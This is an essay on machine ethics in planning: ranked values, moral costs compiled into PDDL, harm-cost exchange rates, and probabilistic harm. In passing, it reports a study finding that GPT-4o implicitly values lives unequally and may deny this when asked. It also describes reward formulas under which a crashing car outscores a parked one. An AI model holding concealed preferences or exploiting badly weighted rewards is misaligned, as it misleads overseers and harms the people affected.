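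In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues prove that such an agent chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. They use model checking, in which a program checks every possible run of a system. According to Dennis, one check covered every combination of violated concerns. Another varied which landing sites were available and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was available. These proofs show that the agent follows its ranking, but they can't show that the ranking is right or that the annotations are complete.

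### Ranking values and goals

Grandi and colleagues rank their temporal-logic values in a similar way. They use the term "moral conflict" for situations where no plan satisfies every value. The agent then has to decide which to give up.

The modeller sorts the values into sets Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on, with the most important in Ω₁. Let Satₖ(π) be the set of values in Ωₖ that plan π satisfies. Grandi and colleagues define two ways to compare plans π₁ and π₂:

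- Qualitative: find the first rank k at which Satₖ(π₁) and Satₖ(π₂) differ. The plan π₂ is better if it satisfies everything in that rank that π₁ satisfies, and something more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other violates, neither is better.
- Quantitative: find the first rank at which the plans satisfy different numbers of values. The plan that satisfies more is better.

If one plan ranks above another in the qualitative ordering, it also ranks above it in the quantitative ordering, because a set that strictly contains another has more members. The two orderings can differ when neither set contains the other.

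Suppose a care robot on its medicine round sees a confused patient heading for some icy steps. It can stop her by falsely telling her that her daughter is waiting indoors and by explaining her diagnosis to a visitor who can hold the door shut, but this delays the round. If it carries on with the round instead, she goes out and falls.

| Value | Rank | Stop her | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(nobody injured) | 1 | satisfied | violated |
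| G(nobody deceived) | 1 | violated | satisfied |
| G(no diagnosis revealed) | 1 | violated | satisfied |
| G(round not delayed) | 2 | violated | satisfied |

Under the quantitative ordering, carrying on is better because it satisfies two rank-1 values, while stopping her satisfies only one. Under the qualitative ordering, neither plan is better, so a planner could return either.

If the modeller deletes the value about deception, each plan satisfies one value of rank 1. The quantitative ordering treats this as a tie and moves on to rank 2, where it favours the plan without the delay, so the robot lets the patient fall and finishes its round on time. The qualitative ordering never reaches rank 2, because the plans satisfy different values in rank 1. If the modeller puts injury in a rank of its own above the other values, both orderings favour stopping the patient. Because the quantitative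 ordering counts values, it is safe only if those within a rank are about equally important. The qualitative ordering doesn't need that assumption, but it often leaves the choice open.

The agent also has goals, which Grandi and colleagues call desires. A number μ, the agent's "degree of morality", determines how these desires rank against its values. With two ranks of values, the desires come below both when μ = 3, between them when μ = 2, and above both when μ = 1. Weld and Etzioni's fixed order, with the goal between dont-disturb and restore, corresponds to μ = 2.

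The hospital robot that delivers blood has "never dangerous" in rank 1 and "never annoying" in rank 2. Its desires are to reach its destination and to avoid delay. The table shows whether the robot asks the person in its way to move or sounds its air horn.

| Degree of morality | Away from the operating theatre | Near the operating theatre |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 3 | ask | ask |
| μ = 2 | horn | ask |
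| μ = 1 | horn | horn |

Grandi and colleagues suggest μ = 2 for an urgent delivery to an operation in progress. They would rule out μ = 1 for this robot, so that its goals can never override safety.

The name "degree of morality" is misleading here. An urgent delivery matters because a patient may die without the blood, which is a moral reason. Yet the model represents urgency by lowering the robot's degree of morality and giving more weight to its own desires. Adding the patient's survival to the ranked values would be clearer. Without that value, a robot at μ = 3 that could get past only by using the horn would fail to deliver the blood to avoid annoying someone.

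A program can compare two given plans in polynomial time, but deciding whether a better plan of limited length exists is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. The verdicts are easy to explain because the choice between two plans always depends on a single value or set of values. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is less suited to values that plans can satisfy to different degrees. For example, hitting one person and hitting ten both violate G(nobody injured), and a two-minute delay counts the same as a two-hour one.

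### Turning moral rules into costs

Numerical penalties can represent such degrees. *Explaining ethical planning using ASP* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2020) describes a self-driving car that has to take its passengers to hospital quickly. It can use a slow side road or a fast highway with a toll barrier. At the barrier, it can either show its own identity and get a fine, or lie by showing a false one to avoid the fine.

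Reaching the hospital has a utility of 10, using the highway 5, a fine −6 and a lie −2. The side road therefore scores 10, the highway with the true identity scores 10 + 5 − 6 = 9, and the highway with the false identity scores 10 + 5 − 2 = 13, so the plan that involves lying has the highest total. The model also contains a separate rule that prohibits lying, and when that rule applies, the side road has the highest total.

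Part of the program handles the utilities by comparing the actions available at each moment. At the start, driving to the toll and driving to the side road both score 0, so this comparison gives the car no reason to choose the side road. If it drives to the toll and may not lie, it ends up with 9 instead of 10. To avoid this, the program has to compare whole plans, as an ordinary cost-minimizing planner does.

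*Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny et al., 2021) introduces "ethical rules", which express preferences among morally significant features of a plan and can represent several ethical theories. The paper shows how to compile these rules into soft goals in PDDL, that is, how to rewrite the problem so that an existing planner can solve it. Jedwabny's 2022 thesis, *A preference-based approach to machine ethics for automated planning*, shows how to translate such rules into ordinary PDDL with action costs.

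*Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) gives a general way to turn soft goals into action costs. The hospital problem is small enough to show how it works. If the side road takes 15 minutes and the highway 10, the highway's advantage of 5 becomes a difference in travel time. Reaching the hospital is a hard goal. Avoiding a lie is a soft goal worth 2, and avoiding a fine is one worth 6.

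The compilation adds a final phase in which the planner settles its moral accounts. In PDDL, the part that deals with lying looks like this:

```
(:action show-false-identity
  :precondition (and (normal-mode) (at toll) (not (barrier-open)))
  :effect (and (barrier-open) (lied)))

(:action end
  :precondition (normal-mode)
  :effect (and (end-mode) (not (normal-mode))))

(:action collect-honesty
  :precondition (and (end-mode) (not (lied)) (not (honesty-settled)))
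  :effect (honesty-settled))

(:action forgo-honesty
  :precondition (and (end-mode) (lied) (not (honesty-settled)))
  :effect (and (honesty-settled) (increase (total-cost) 2)))
```

The compilation works as follows:

1. Every real action, such as driving or showing an identity, gets the extra precondition normal-mode.
2. The action "end" switches normal-mode off for good, so the car can do nothing more in the world.
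3. The modeller adds honesty-settled to the goal, so every plan must include either collect-honesty or forgo-honesty.
4. If the car has not lied, collect-honesty is available and costs nothing. If it has lied, only forgo-honesty is available, at a cost of 2.
5. A similar pair of actions settles the fine, at a cost of 0 or 6.

Without the "end" action, the planner could collect honesty at the house, before the car has lied, and then have the car lie at the toll.

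| Plan | Original utility | Travel time | Moral penalty | Compiled cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side road | 10 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Highway, true identity | 9 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Highway, false identity | 13 | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The utility and the compiled cost add up to 25 in every row, so the plan with the lowest cost also has the highest utility. Keyder and Geffner prove that this sum is constant for any given problem.

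The compilation also works well in practice. Keyder and Geffner tested it on 180 problems from a planning competition's soft-goals track. The best specialised planner solved 71 of the original problems, and an ordinary optimal planner solved 78 of the compiled versions. In a separate test of planners that don't have to find the optimal plan, an ordinary planner produced the best plan or tied for it on 97 of 110 problems, compared with 34 for the best specialised planner. A modeller who can express a moral rule as a soft goal therefore doesn't need a special ethical planner.

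The car still lies, because the penalty for lying is 2 and the lie saves 5 minutes compared with the side road. It would take the side road if the penalty were more than 5, but how to justify such a figure is a separate question. A very large penalty can have the same effect as a strict priority. In this problem, any penalty above 6 makes lying worse than both honest plans. But if roadworks closed the side road and added an hour to the honest route through the toll, a penalty of 7 would no longer prevent the lie, whereas a hard constraint or a higher rank would prevent it however long the delay.

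The method covers rules about facts in the final state, including permanent markers such as "lied" and combinations of facts. It can't distinguish a means from a side effect, because the switch and footbridge plans end with the same number of deaths. To forbid the push but allow the switch, the modeller could penalise the act of pushing, as with moral labels.

### Who writes the rules

Someone has to write these rules for every setting. A passenger's medical emergency may justify an unauthorised shortcut that would be wrong on a leisure trip, as Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) point out in *Principles2Plan*. They built a prototype of the same name in which a language model drafts the rules and a person corrects them:

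1. The user uploads the planning problem in PDDL, states any assumptions, and names general principles such as privacy or beneficence.
2. The language model proposes rules for that situation in plain English and explains each one. Each rule has features, such as "dishonesty", that count for or against a plan.
3. The user adds, deletes or edits rules and gives each feature a significance from 1 to 5.
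4. The language model turns the rules into code in PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL for ethical rules, and the user checks it.
5. The system uses Jedwabny's method to translate the code into action costs. It then runs Fast Downward, a standard planner, and displays the result next to the plan that the same planner finds without the rules.

Zhong and colleagues report two figures from an earlier evaluation, which tested the underlying method but not the prototype or its users. The generated rules had an average similarity of 0.82 on Sentence-BERT, a program that converts sentences into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. Code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits". The evaluation covered nine scenarios in three domains, according to their research group's page, *Machine Ethics*.

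Neither figure measures whether the rules were morally sound. Sentence-BERT compares meaning only roughly, so it can rate "the robot may lie to a patient" as close to "the robot may not lie to a patient" because the sentences share nearly all their words. The 82.2% measures whether the method produced usable code, with some human help. The language model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, from early 2025, so a current model would probably do better at the coding.

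The human check is also limited by what the reviewers can understand. Zhong and colleagues designed the system for experts in fields such as elderly care, but acknowledge that these experts are unlikely to know PDDL. A nurse could spot a bad rule in plain English and still miss a mistake in the code that the planner uses. She also can't tell from the 4 given to dishonesty how many minutes of delay the planner will accept to avoid a lie.

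### A doctrine as training text

Developers can also train a language model on a moral doctrine, with no planner to enforce it. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four "constitutions", or statements of principle, in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. Under the consequentialist one, the model should judge actions by their results. The deontological one, based on Kant, sets rules that hold whatever the consequences. The virtue-ethical one emphasises traits such as honesty and justice, and the "subordinate" one requires the model to serve human goals and defer to human authority.

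The researchers started with Mistral-7B, a small language model, and trained it to be helpful without any safety training. They then collected its answers to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time of day to rob a shop. A larger model criticised and rewrote each answer according to one of the constitutions, and the researchers trained the small model on the rewritten answers. Each version was trained on 1,000 examples, half about safety and half about ordinary helpfulness.

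The researchers trained four "broad" models, one for each constitution, on many kinds of safety examples. To test whether a doctrine learned in one area would carry over to others, they also trained eight "narrow" models, each on examples about only harassment or only illegal acts.

More than 90% of the original model's answers to a set of harmful requests were unsafe. Even the least safe of the models trained only on harassment reduced that share by about 56 percentage points. The consequentialist model was the safest of this group, while the virtue-ethical model was the safest of those trained on varied examples. The doctrine that works best with varied examples may therefore not generalize best from a narrow set.

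Del Pinal and colleagues also tested whether each model had learned its own doctrine or had just become better behaved. They showed each model 360 statements about ethics and asked whether it would make each one. A model could get up to 4 points for agreeing with its own doctrine more than with the others, and up to 4 more for agreeing with that doctrine more than the other models did.

| Constitution | Broad model | Narrow models |
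|---|---|---|
| Virtue-ethical | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The consequentialist and deontological results are the most informative, because training moved these models in opposite directions. The virtue-ethical score is weaker evidence, since the original model's answers already tended to agree with virtue ethics. The broad subordinate model scored low mainly because its answers were hedged, and they openly disagreed with only 5% of the statements about deference.

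The deontological constitution forbids treating persons merely as instruments of others' goals, which is close to the means condition in double effect. But the test only measures which statements a model agrees with. A model could agree with a statement about having a duty to follow moral rules regardless of the consequences, for example, and still recommend pushing the man off the footbridge. To find out whether the models learned from the text to tell a means from a side effect, researchers would have to give them matched stories like those that Cushman and colleagues gave to people. A trained model's rule has to be inferred from its answers because, unlike a planner's rule, it can't be read in code.

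## Setting an exchange rate between harm and task cost

The self-driving car at the toll barrier lied because its model gave a lie a penalty of 2 points and each minute of travel a penalty of 1 point, and the lie saved 5 minutes. The modeller had in effect decided that avoiding a lie was worth 2 minutes of the passengers' time. Every planner that adds harm and task cost together contains such an exchange rate, even if nobody chose it on purpose.

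### The rate inside a weighted sum

Suppose a planner minimises

a × harm + b × task cost,

where a and b are positive weights. Two plans tie when the extra harm in one, multiplied by a, equals the extra task cost of the other, multiplied by b. One unit of harm is therefore worth a/b units of task cost. With a = 60, b = 2 and time in seconds, the planner will accept another unit of harm if that saves more than 30 seconds. Doubling both weights makes no difference, because with two objectives a weighted sum depends only on the ratio of the weights, as *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) points out.

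Leaving harm out of the sum sets the exchange rate at zero. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) describes how this happened at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In 1950 RAND finished a study that compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the one that would do the most damage to the Soviet Union within a fixed budget. RAND's analysts saw no way to quantify the value of aircrews' lives, so they gave them no weight. The winning plan used large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys, and it infuriated Air Force commanders, many of whom were former pilots.

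Designers can also include a harm and still get the rate badly wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined scoring formulas that researchers had used to train driving programs. Nine of them allowed a comparison between a car that stays parked and one that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of those gave the car that crashed a better score. A modeller can look for such errors by increasing the cost of a harmless plan until it ties with a harmful one. If nobody would defend the exchange rate implied by the tie, the weights are wrong.

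Trained systems can have exchange rates that nobody wrote down. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred such rates from language models' preferences between outcomes. GPT-4o implicitly valued a life in the United States well below one in China, and a life in China below one in Pakistan. The same model might deny these preferences if asked directly.

### What a rescue robot will pay for a life

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, print their formula, so anyone can work out the rate. A simulated vehicle drives around a grid, picks up victims and takes them to a safe haven. The utility of a state is

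100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time.

A death therefore counts as much as 100 units of time. The scores for a rescued victim and a dead one differ by 200, so if saving somebody adds more than 200 units of time to the mission, the formula gives a better score to the mission in which that person dies.

This is very unlikely in the experiment. The grid is 20 by 20 cells, an ordinary move takes 1 unit, and the vehicle must reach a victim within 45 units. Even if it used all 45 and then drove between opposite corners, which takes at most 38 moves, the trip would last 83 units. Hazards that slow the vehicle could add to this, but only an extreme map would bring the total to 200. On a grid ten times as wide and high, with deadlines to match, a rescue could take more than 800 units. With the same weights, including the same value for a life, the planner would then leave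 some distant victims to die.

Who gets rescued also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The utilitarian agent compares its current state with the state just after it has picked up a nearby victim. If the victim is five ordinary moves away, the detour gains 50 points and adds 5 to the task cost, so the agent goes. The comparison stops at the pick-up, so if the detour makes the agent miss the deadline of the victim it was sent to save, the agent doesn't count the 100 points for that death.

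### When breaking a rule also costs time

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested five agents on 1,000 random maps. Each map had five victims, one of whom the user had assigned to the agent, and five hazard zones of 16 cells each. The vehicle could carry two people. Entering a hazard cell always violated a norm, and in one of the experiment's two versions it also took 5 extra units of time. The table shows how often each agent completed the assigned rescue.

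| Agent | Behaviour | Hazards cost time | Hazards cost no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | heads for the assigned victim and ignores hazards | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | also picks up nearby victims if that raises utility | lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | heads for the assigned victim and avoids hazards | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | picks up nearby victims and avoids hazards | relatively low | 50.7% |
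| Dutiful | does the same, but only if it can still save the assigned victim | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The deontic agent beat the amoral one by almost 9 percentage points when hazards slowed the agents down, but trailed it by 19 points when they didn't. The deontic agent's results barely changed between the two conditions. The amoral agent did worse with slow hazards because it took the shortest route through them even when a longer route would have been faster. A planner that minimised time would have gone round those hazards without any norm.

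The norm and the time cost have to be separated before we can draw moral conclusions from the results. If breaking a rule also wastes time, an agent that obeys the rule on principle and one that is just in a hurry may take the same route, and neither gives anything up. The norm conflicts with the task only when the forbidden route is faster. The version without the time penalty isolates that conflict, and there the norm leaves about 19 in every 100 assigned victims unrescued. The hazard zones cover up to 80 of the 400 cells, so many of these victims were probably inside a zone, where the deontic agent will not go. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the norm protects, which the model doesn't specify. If the hazard threatens only the vehicle, the loss looks far too high.

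The time penalty also changes the exchange rate, even if the weights stay the same. If hazard exposure counts one point per cell, the utilitarian agent loses 1 point more by entering a hazard than by making an ordinary move in one version, and 6 points more in the other.

Without the time penalty, the utilitarian-deontic agent rescued 1.36 people per mission, fewer than the dutiful agent's 1.54. A low completion rate alone would not show this, since an agent that abandons its assigned victim may save somebody else. The dutiful agent treats the assigned rescue as a hard constraint and uses the utility formula only to evaluate detours that still allow it, so it never gives up the assigned victim for more points while it can still save that person.

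### Making the penalty very large

If the planner accepts harm too easily, the modeller will usually raise the penalty. A large enough penalty reproduces strict priority. Suppose harm comes in whole units, each unit adds a penalty of M, and the task costs of any two plans differ by at most D. If M is greater than D, the planner always chooses the plan with less harm, because the other plan's harm penalty is at least M higher and its task cost is at most D lower. If M is smaller than D, a large enough reduction in task cost can outweigh a unit of harm.

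The greatest possible task cost is a safe value for D. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to put completed repair work strictly ahead of travel costs, by calculating a bound and adding 1.

D can grow after somebody has chosen M. If the penalty for man=injured is 1,000, the robot that can save 20 seconds by driving over a sleeping man will go round him on a single errand. But if it has to pass him 60 times during a shift, going round him every time adds 1,200 seconds. Because man=injured is a single fact, the penalty is 1,000 however often the robot runs him over, so the planner selects a plan that does. The penalty therefore has to grow with the length of the job, and if the job has no fixed end, there may be no penalty large enough.

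The weight that a system needs can also depend on where it starts. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) proves, for its own type of learning agent, that a sufficient finite weight exists if at least one ethical policy does, but the proof doesn't give its size. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calculates the required weight for a simulated agent with rewards for its task, for not pushing people and for rescuing them. A weight of 0.53 guaranteed ethical behaviour from the usual starting state, but covering all possible states required 3.56, a difference that tests starting only from the usual state would have missed.

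With several tiers of value, each penalty has to exceed everything below it put together. Suppose a robot works shifts of 28,800 seconds and could at worst break 100 objects and injure 50 people:

| Tier | Smallest safe penalty per unit |
|---|---|
| One second of delay | 1 |
| One broken object | 28,801 |
| One injury | 2,908,901 |
| One death | 148,353,951 |

If the program stores costs as signed 32-bit integers, the largest cost it can hold is 2,147,483,647. The cost assigned to fifteen deaths exceeds that limit. In many programming languages the total would then wrap round to a negative number, and the planner would treat a plan that kills fifteen people as having a very low cost.

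Modellers often choose smaller weights that happen to work. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) gives the standard method, which sets each tier's weight to a large constant B times the weight of the tier below. Its experiments used B = 2, which gave the correct priority order on the instances solved in time. In general, though, B = 2 means that three units of a lower value outweigh one unit of the value above it.

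A change of units can cause the same problem. If someone switches the robot's clock from seconds to milliseconds but leaves the penalty at 1,000, the robot will injure a person to save a little over one second. The error can go unnoticed because the software still runs and returns optimal plans.

Harms that vary by degree cause a different problem, because they have no smallest unit. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) examines which weights make a weighted sum reproduce a strict priority order, for penalties proportional to a violation and to its square. Squared penalties are risky because they can make small violations worthwhile. Suppose coming x metres too close to a person saves 10x seconds and incurs a penalty of 1,000x². At 5 millimetres too close, the robot saves 0.05 and the penalty is only 0.025, so it comes too close. Raising the penalty makes the violation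 smaller but never removes it. If the penalty were proportional to x, any rate above 10 per metre would stop the robot from coming too close at all.

A planner can avoid setting an exchange rate by never adding harm and task cost together. It first finds the lowest harm any plan can achieve, then picks the plan with the lowest task cost among those with that much harm. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain that the two numbers generally have to stay separate because no single number preserves a strict priority order when each can take any value in a range. But under strict priority the smallest reduction in harm outweighs any difference in task cost, so a robot may take an hour's detour to spare somebody a bruise. Whether it should take the detour depends on how harm and cost are related, which philosophers and economists disagree about.

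### Putting a price on risk

Most economists think lives and money can be traded off at some rate. After the bombing study, economists at RAND argued that there must be "some exchange ratio between human lives and dollars", since no society will spend without limit to save a soldier. Banzhaf recounts that Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, tried in 1963 to infer the ratio from the Air Force's decisions. Designing an ejection capsule for one type of bomber would cost an estimated $80 million, and Carlson assumed it would save between one and three lives a year. After adding running costs and likely overruns, he concluded that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at at least $1.17 million to $9 million.

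Five years later his supervisor, Thomas Schelling, asked instead what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Suppose a policy lowers the risk by 1 in 500,000 for each of a million people, saving two lives on average. If each person would pay $28.40 for this, the total is $28.4 million, or $14.2 million per life saved. Economists call that figure the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives the same figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

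A modeller could put this into a planner. If an hour of the robot's time is worth $20, one death equals 710,000 hours of delay, or about 81 years. The rescue formula, at 100 time units per death, gives a death far less weight unless each unit lasts for most of a year.

The best argument for stating an exchange rate is that people who refuse to do so often end up giving harm a value of zero. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on ozone and fine particles because it considered the estimates too uncertain, but it still counts what the rules cost companies. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong*, object that this biases the analysis towards weaker rules, and that the cost estimates are uncertain too. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, replied that it would still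 consider lives saved when setting limits (ABC News, 2026). He may be right, but health benefits without a dollar value are hard to compare with costs that have one.

The main objection is that the value of a statistical life measures what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. It doesn't follow that a company may run over a particular man whenever the delay would cost it more than $14.2 million. Schelling excluded the death of a known person from his analysis. The figure is better suited to choosing a speed limit for a fleet of delivery robots than to deciding whether one of them may drive over someone it has detected on the floor.

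A planner built on this view needs only a weighted sum, but the modeller should record the rate with its units and date. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and using it with 2025 costs would undervalue a life by 36%.

### No common unit, or no answer

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses "incommensurable" to describe options that are incomparable in this sense.

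People can often rank options without a common unit. Jack Hirshleifer, one of the RAND economists, called lives and dollars "incommensurable, but unfortunately the planners must compare them". Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which nobody needs an exchange rate to do. This is the best argument against insisting on a rate, because we are far more certain of the judgement than of any number we could attach to it.

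A planner that follows this has to keep separate totals and rank them. In their drone example, Bonnemains and colleagues sort facts into "fields", one for people and one for goods. If the modeller doesn't rank the fields, their utilitarian test returns "undetermined" for both protecting the civilians and destroying the missile launcher. If the modeller ranks people above goods, the test selects protecting the civilians.

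Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking ignores the amount of harm. One sprained ankle would count as worse than the loss of every painting in a museum. The modeller can fix this by specifying how many lost paintings are as bad as one sprained ankle, but that reintroduces an exchange rate, even if the rate varies with the amounts.

Incomparability is a stronger claim. Suppose a care robot can get help for a patient quickly by revealing her diagnosis to a neighbour, or leave her in pain for 20 minutes until a nurse arrives. You may think that neither plan is better. If they were equal, a small improvement to one would make it the better plan, so you should prefer to wait once you learn that the nurse will take only 19 minutes. If you are still undecided, the plans were not equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test.

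A weighted sum can't treat two plans as incomparable. It gives each plan a total, so either one total is larger or the two are equal, and if they are equal, shortening one plan by a minute makes it the better one. Wang argues that the assumption that all plans are comparable is built into optimisation itself.

Some philosophers reply that one plan is always better or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. Wang describes this as a minority view. A more practical reply is that the robot has to do something, and whatever it does will look like a preference. That is true, but picking one of two incomparable plans is different from judging it to be better. A planner that can distinguish picking from judging can ask somebody when plans are incomparable, and it won't report an arbitrary choice as a moral verdict.

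### Rules that give way when enough is at stake

Threshold deontology holds that a constraint such as "do not kill" applies even when breaking it would do more good, but only up to a point. On this view, you may not push a man off a bridge to save five people, but you may to save a million. The view is appealing because most people find it hard to accept either letting the million die, as an absolute rule would require, or pushing the man to save five, as a plain sum of lives would permit.

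The standard objection is that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If it is 1,000, pushing the man is forbidden when it would save 999 people but permitted when it would save 1,000. A philosopher can answer that the boundary is vague, as it is for baldness, but a programmer has to choose a specific number.

Writing the view into a planner raises a further problem. A rule that permits one killing only if it saves at least 1,000 lives behaves, for that one killing, like a penalty of about 1,000 lives, so the threshold is just a very high exchange rate. The defender's best answer is probably to restrict what counts towards the threshold. If 40 million people each avoid a minute's delay, they save about 76 years in total, roughly a lifetime, but under this restriction no amount of saved time justifies the killing. The planner would then have to track task cost separately from grave harms,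 because only grave harms could count towards the threshold.

A threshold can also apply to the harm itself. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. One type of agent had a budget of violations for each run of the game (episode). With a budget of one, the agent keeps almost all of its game score after one violation and almost none after two, and it also loses 1 point per violation. An episode with a game score of 20 and one violation is therefore worth about 19, and one with a score of 30 and two violations about −2.

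*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that an ordinary reward function can express only linear weightings of several objectives, so it cannot express thresholds or strict priorities.

Singh and colleagues compared methods at the same average game score and found similar average violation rates, but the methods differed in the worst episodes. In the worst tenth, agents with a budget of one averaged 1.04 violations, while agents trained on a weighted sum averaged 2.20. The drawback is that a budget works as an allowance. In the animal-killing task, a violation earned about 2.5 points and counted as 1 against the budget, so an agent with a budget of one had a reason to use it.

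### Offering a person several plans

If no rate is right, the planner can leave the choice to somebody else. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The planner discards the dominated plans and returns the rest. Suppose a hospital robot has three routes at night:

| Route | Patients woken | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0 | 120 |
| Middle | 6 | 70 |
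| Fast | 10 | 20 |

None of these routes dominates another, but a planner that minimizes a weighted sum would never return the middle one. If waking a patient counts as w extra seconds, the middle route beats the quiet one only when w is below 8.3 and beats the fast one only when w is above 12.5, and no value of w meets both conditions. Trying every possible rate can therefore miss undominated plans.

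*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) studies minimising the largest weighted value instead of the sum, a method that can find them all. With a weight of 11 per patient and 1 per second, the quiet route scores 120, the middle one 70 and the fast one 110, so the method selects the middle route. It takes more computing time than the weighted sum. In the path-planning problem that the paper considers, minimising the weighted sum takes polynomial time, while minimising the weighted maximum is NP-hard.

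An undominated plan can still be appalling. A 19-second route that runs over a patient would be on the list of undominated plans because no other route is as fast. The planner therefore needs hard constraints to remove such plans before anyone sees the list. The list also doesn't show which choices are hard, since it can contain plans that are equal, incomparable or clearly worse than others.

Wang suggests using several sets of weights, each representing a reasonable way to trade the values against each other. If the same plan is best under every set, the planner carries it out. If not, the choice is hard. For example, the fast route is better at a rate of 5 seconds per patient, and the quiet route is better at 20. Shortening the quiet route to 115 seconds doesn't change either result, so the method passes the small-improvement test. Wang presents the method as a concept and has not tested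 it. Somebody also still has to decide which rates are reasonable.

Asking a person works best when there is time. Wang describes a liver transplant study that simulated hundreds of allocation policies, plotted the undominated ones by deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, and left the choice to policymakers. For fast decisions, people have to choose the policy beforehand, since a self-driving car, for example, can't consult its passenger several times a minute. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) makes the related point that finding the efficient trade-offs doesn't determine which one to deploy.

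The RAND economists noticed that picking a plan from such a list also reveals an exchange rate. A nurse who chooses the quiet route over the fast one seems to value each patient's sleep at 10 seconds or more of the robot's time, and the planner could use that figure the next night, when nobody is free to answer. But if she found the choice hard and just picked one, the figure is meaningless, and the planner can't tell from her choice alone whether that happened.

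## Harms that are only probable

In the models so far, every action has exactly one outcome, but a real robot that drives past a sleeping man will usually miss him and occasionally run over his hand. Planners represent this uncertainty with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the action. Because the robot can't know in advance which states it will reach, the planner returns a policy, which specifies an action for every state, instead of a fixed list of actions. It normally looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

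The planner can calculate a policy's probability of harm by working backwards. Suppose someone steps out in front of the robot at a blind corner with probability 0.01, and braking then fails to prevent injury with probability 0.1. The risk of injury is 0.1 once the person has stepped out, and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 as the robot approaches the corner.

### Banning every risk

It is unclear how an absolute rule such as "never injure anyone" applies to an action that only might injure someone. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three ways to extend such a rule. If the rule forbids any action with a chance of harm above zero, it forbids almost everything, because nearly every action carries some risk. A robot could injure someone by delivering a meal or by standing still in front of a fire exit. If the rule applies only when harm is certain, it almost never applies.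 The third option is to forbid actions whose probability of harm exceeds some limit between 0 and 1.

Strict priority for avoiding harm doesn't forbid everything, since it only ranks the options, but it has a similar defect. Suppose a robot has three ways past the sleeping man:

| Route | Seconds | Chance of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Close to him | 10 | 2% |
| Round him | 30 | 0.01% |
| Out of the house and round the block | 3,600 | 0.0099% |

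A planner that puts minimising the chance of injury ahead of saving time will send the robot round the block, even though the detour takes almost an hour longer and lowers the risk by only one in a million. When outcomes are certain, many plans tie at zero harm, and the planner can choose the fastest of them. When harms are only probable, two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, so how long a plan takes hardly ever affects the choice.

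### Small risks that add up

A limit of 1% would allow the route around the man and forbid the one close to him. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised what became the standard objection to such limits. In their example, which Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each skier only by shooting him. You may kill a deliberate attacker but never someone who is endangering others by accident, and you aren't sure whether these skiers are acting deliberately.

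Suppose each skier has a 0.7% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Under a 1% limit, you may shoot either one. If you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.993², or about 1.4%, which is over the limit, so you may not shoot both.

If each of a plan's 100 steps carries an independent 0.02% risk of injuring someone, every step is far below a 1% limit, but the whole plan has a risk of 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. The total passes the limit at step 51.

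Tarsney replies that such a moral rule applies to each choice separately, so two permissible shots remain permissible together. Jackson and Smith anticipated this reply with a variant in which you can kill both skiers with one bullet, which seems to be a single act with a risk of 1.4%. Tarsney answers that you still make two choices, because you control separately whether each skier dies. But if the only available shot would kill both, you have only one choice, and the limit forbids it. So on this view, you may kill both skiers with one bullet only if you could have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

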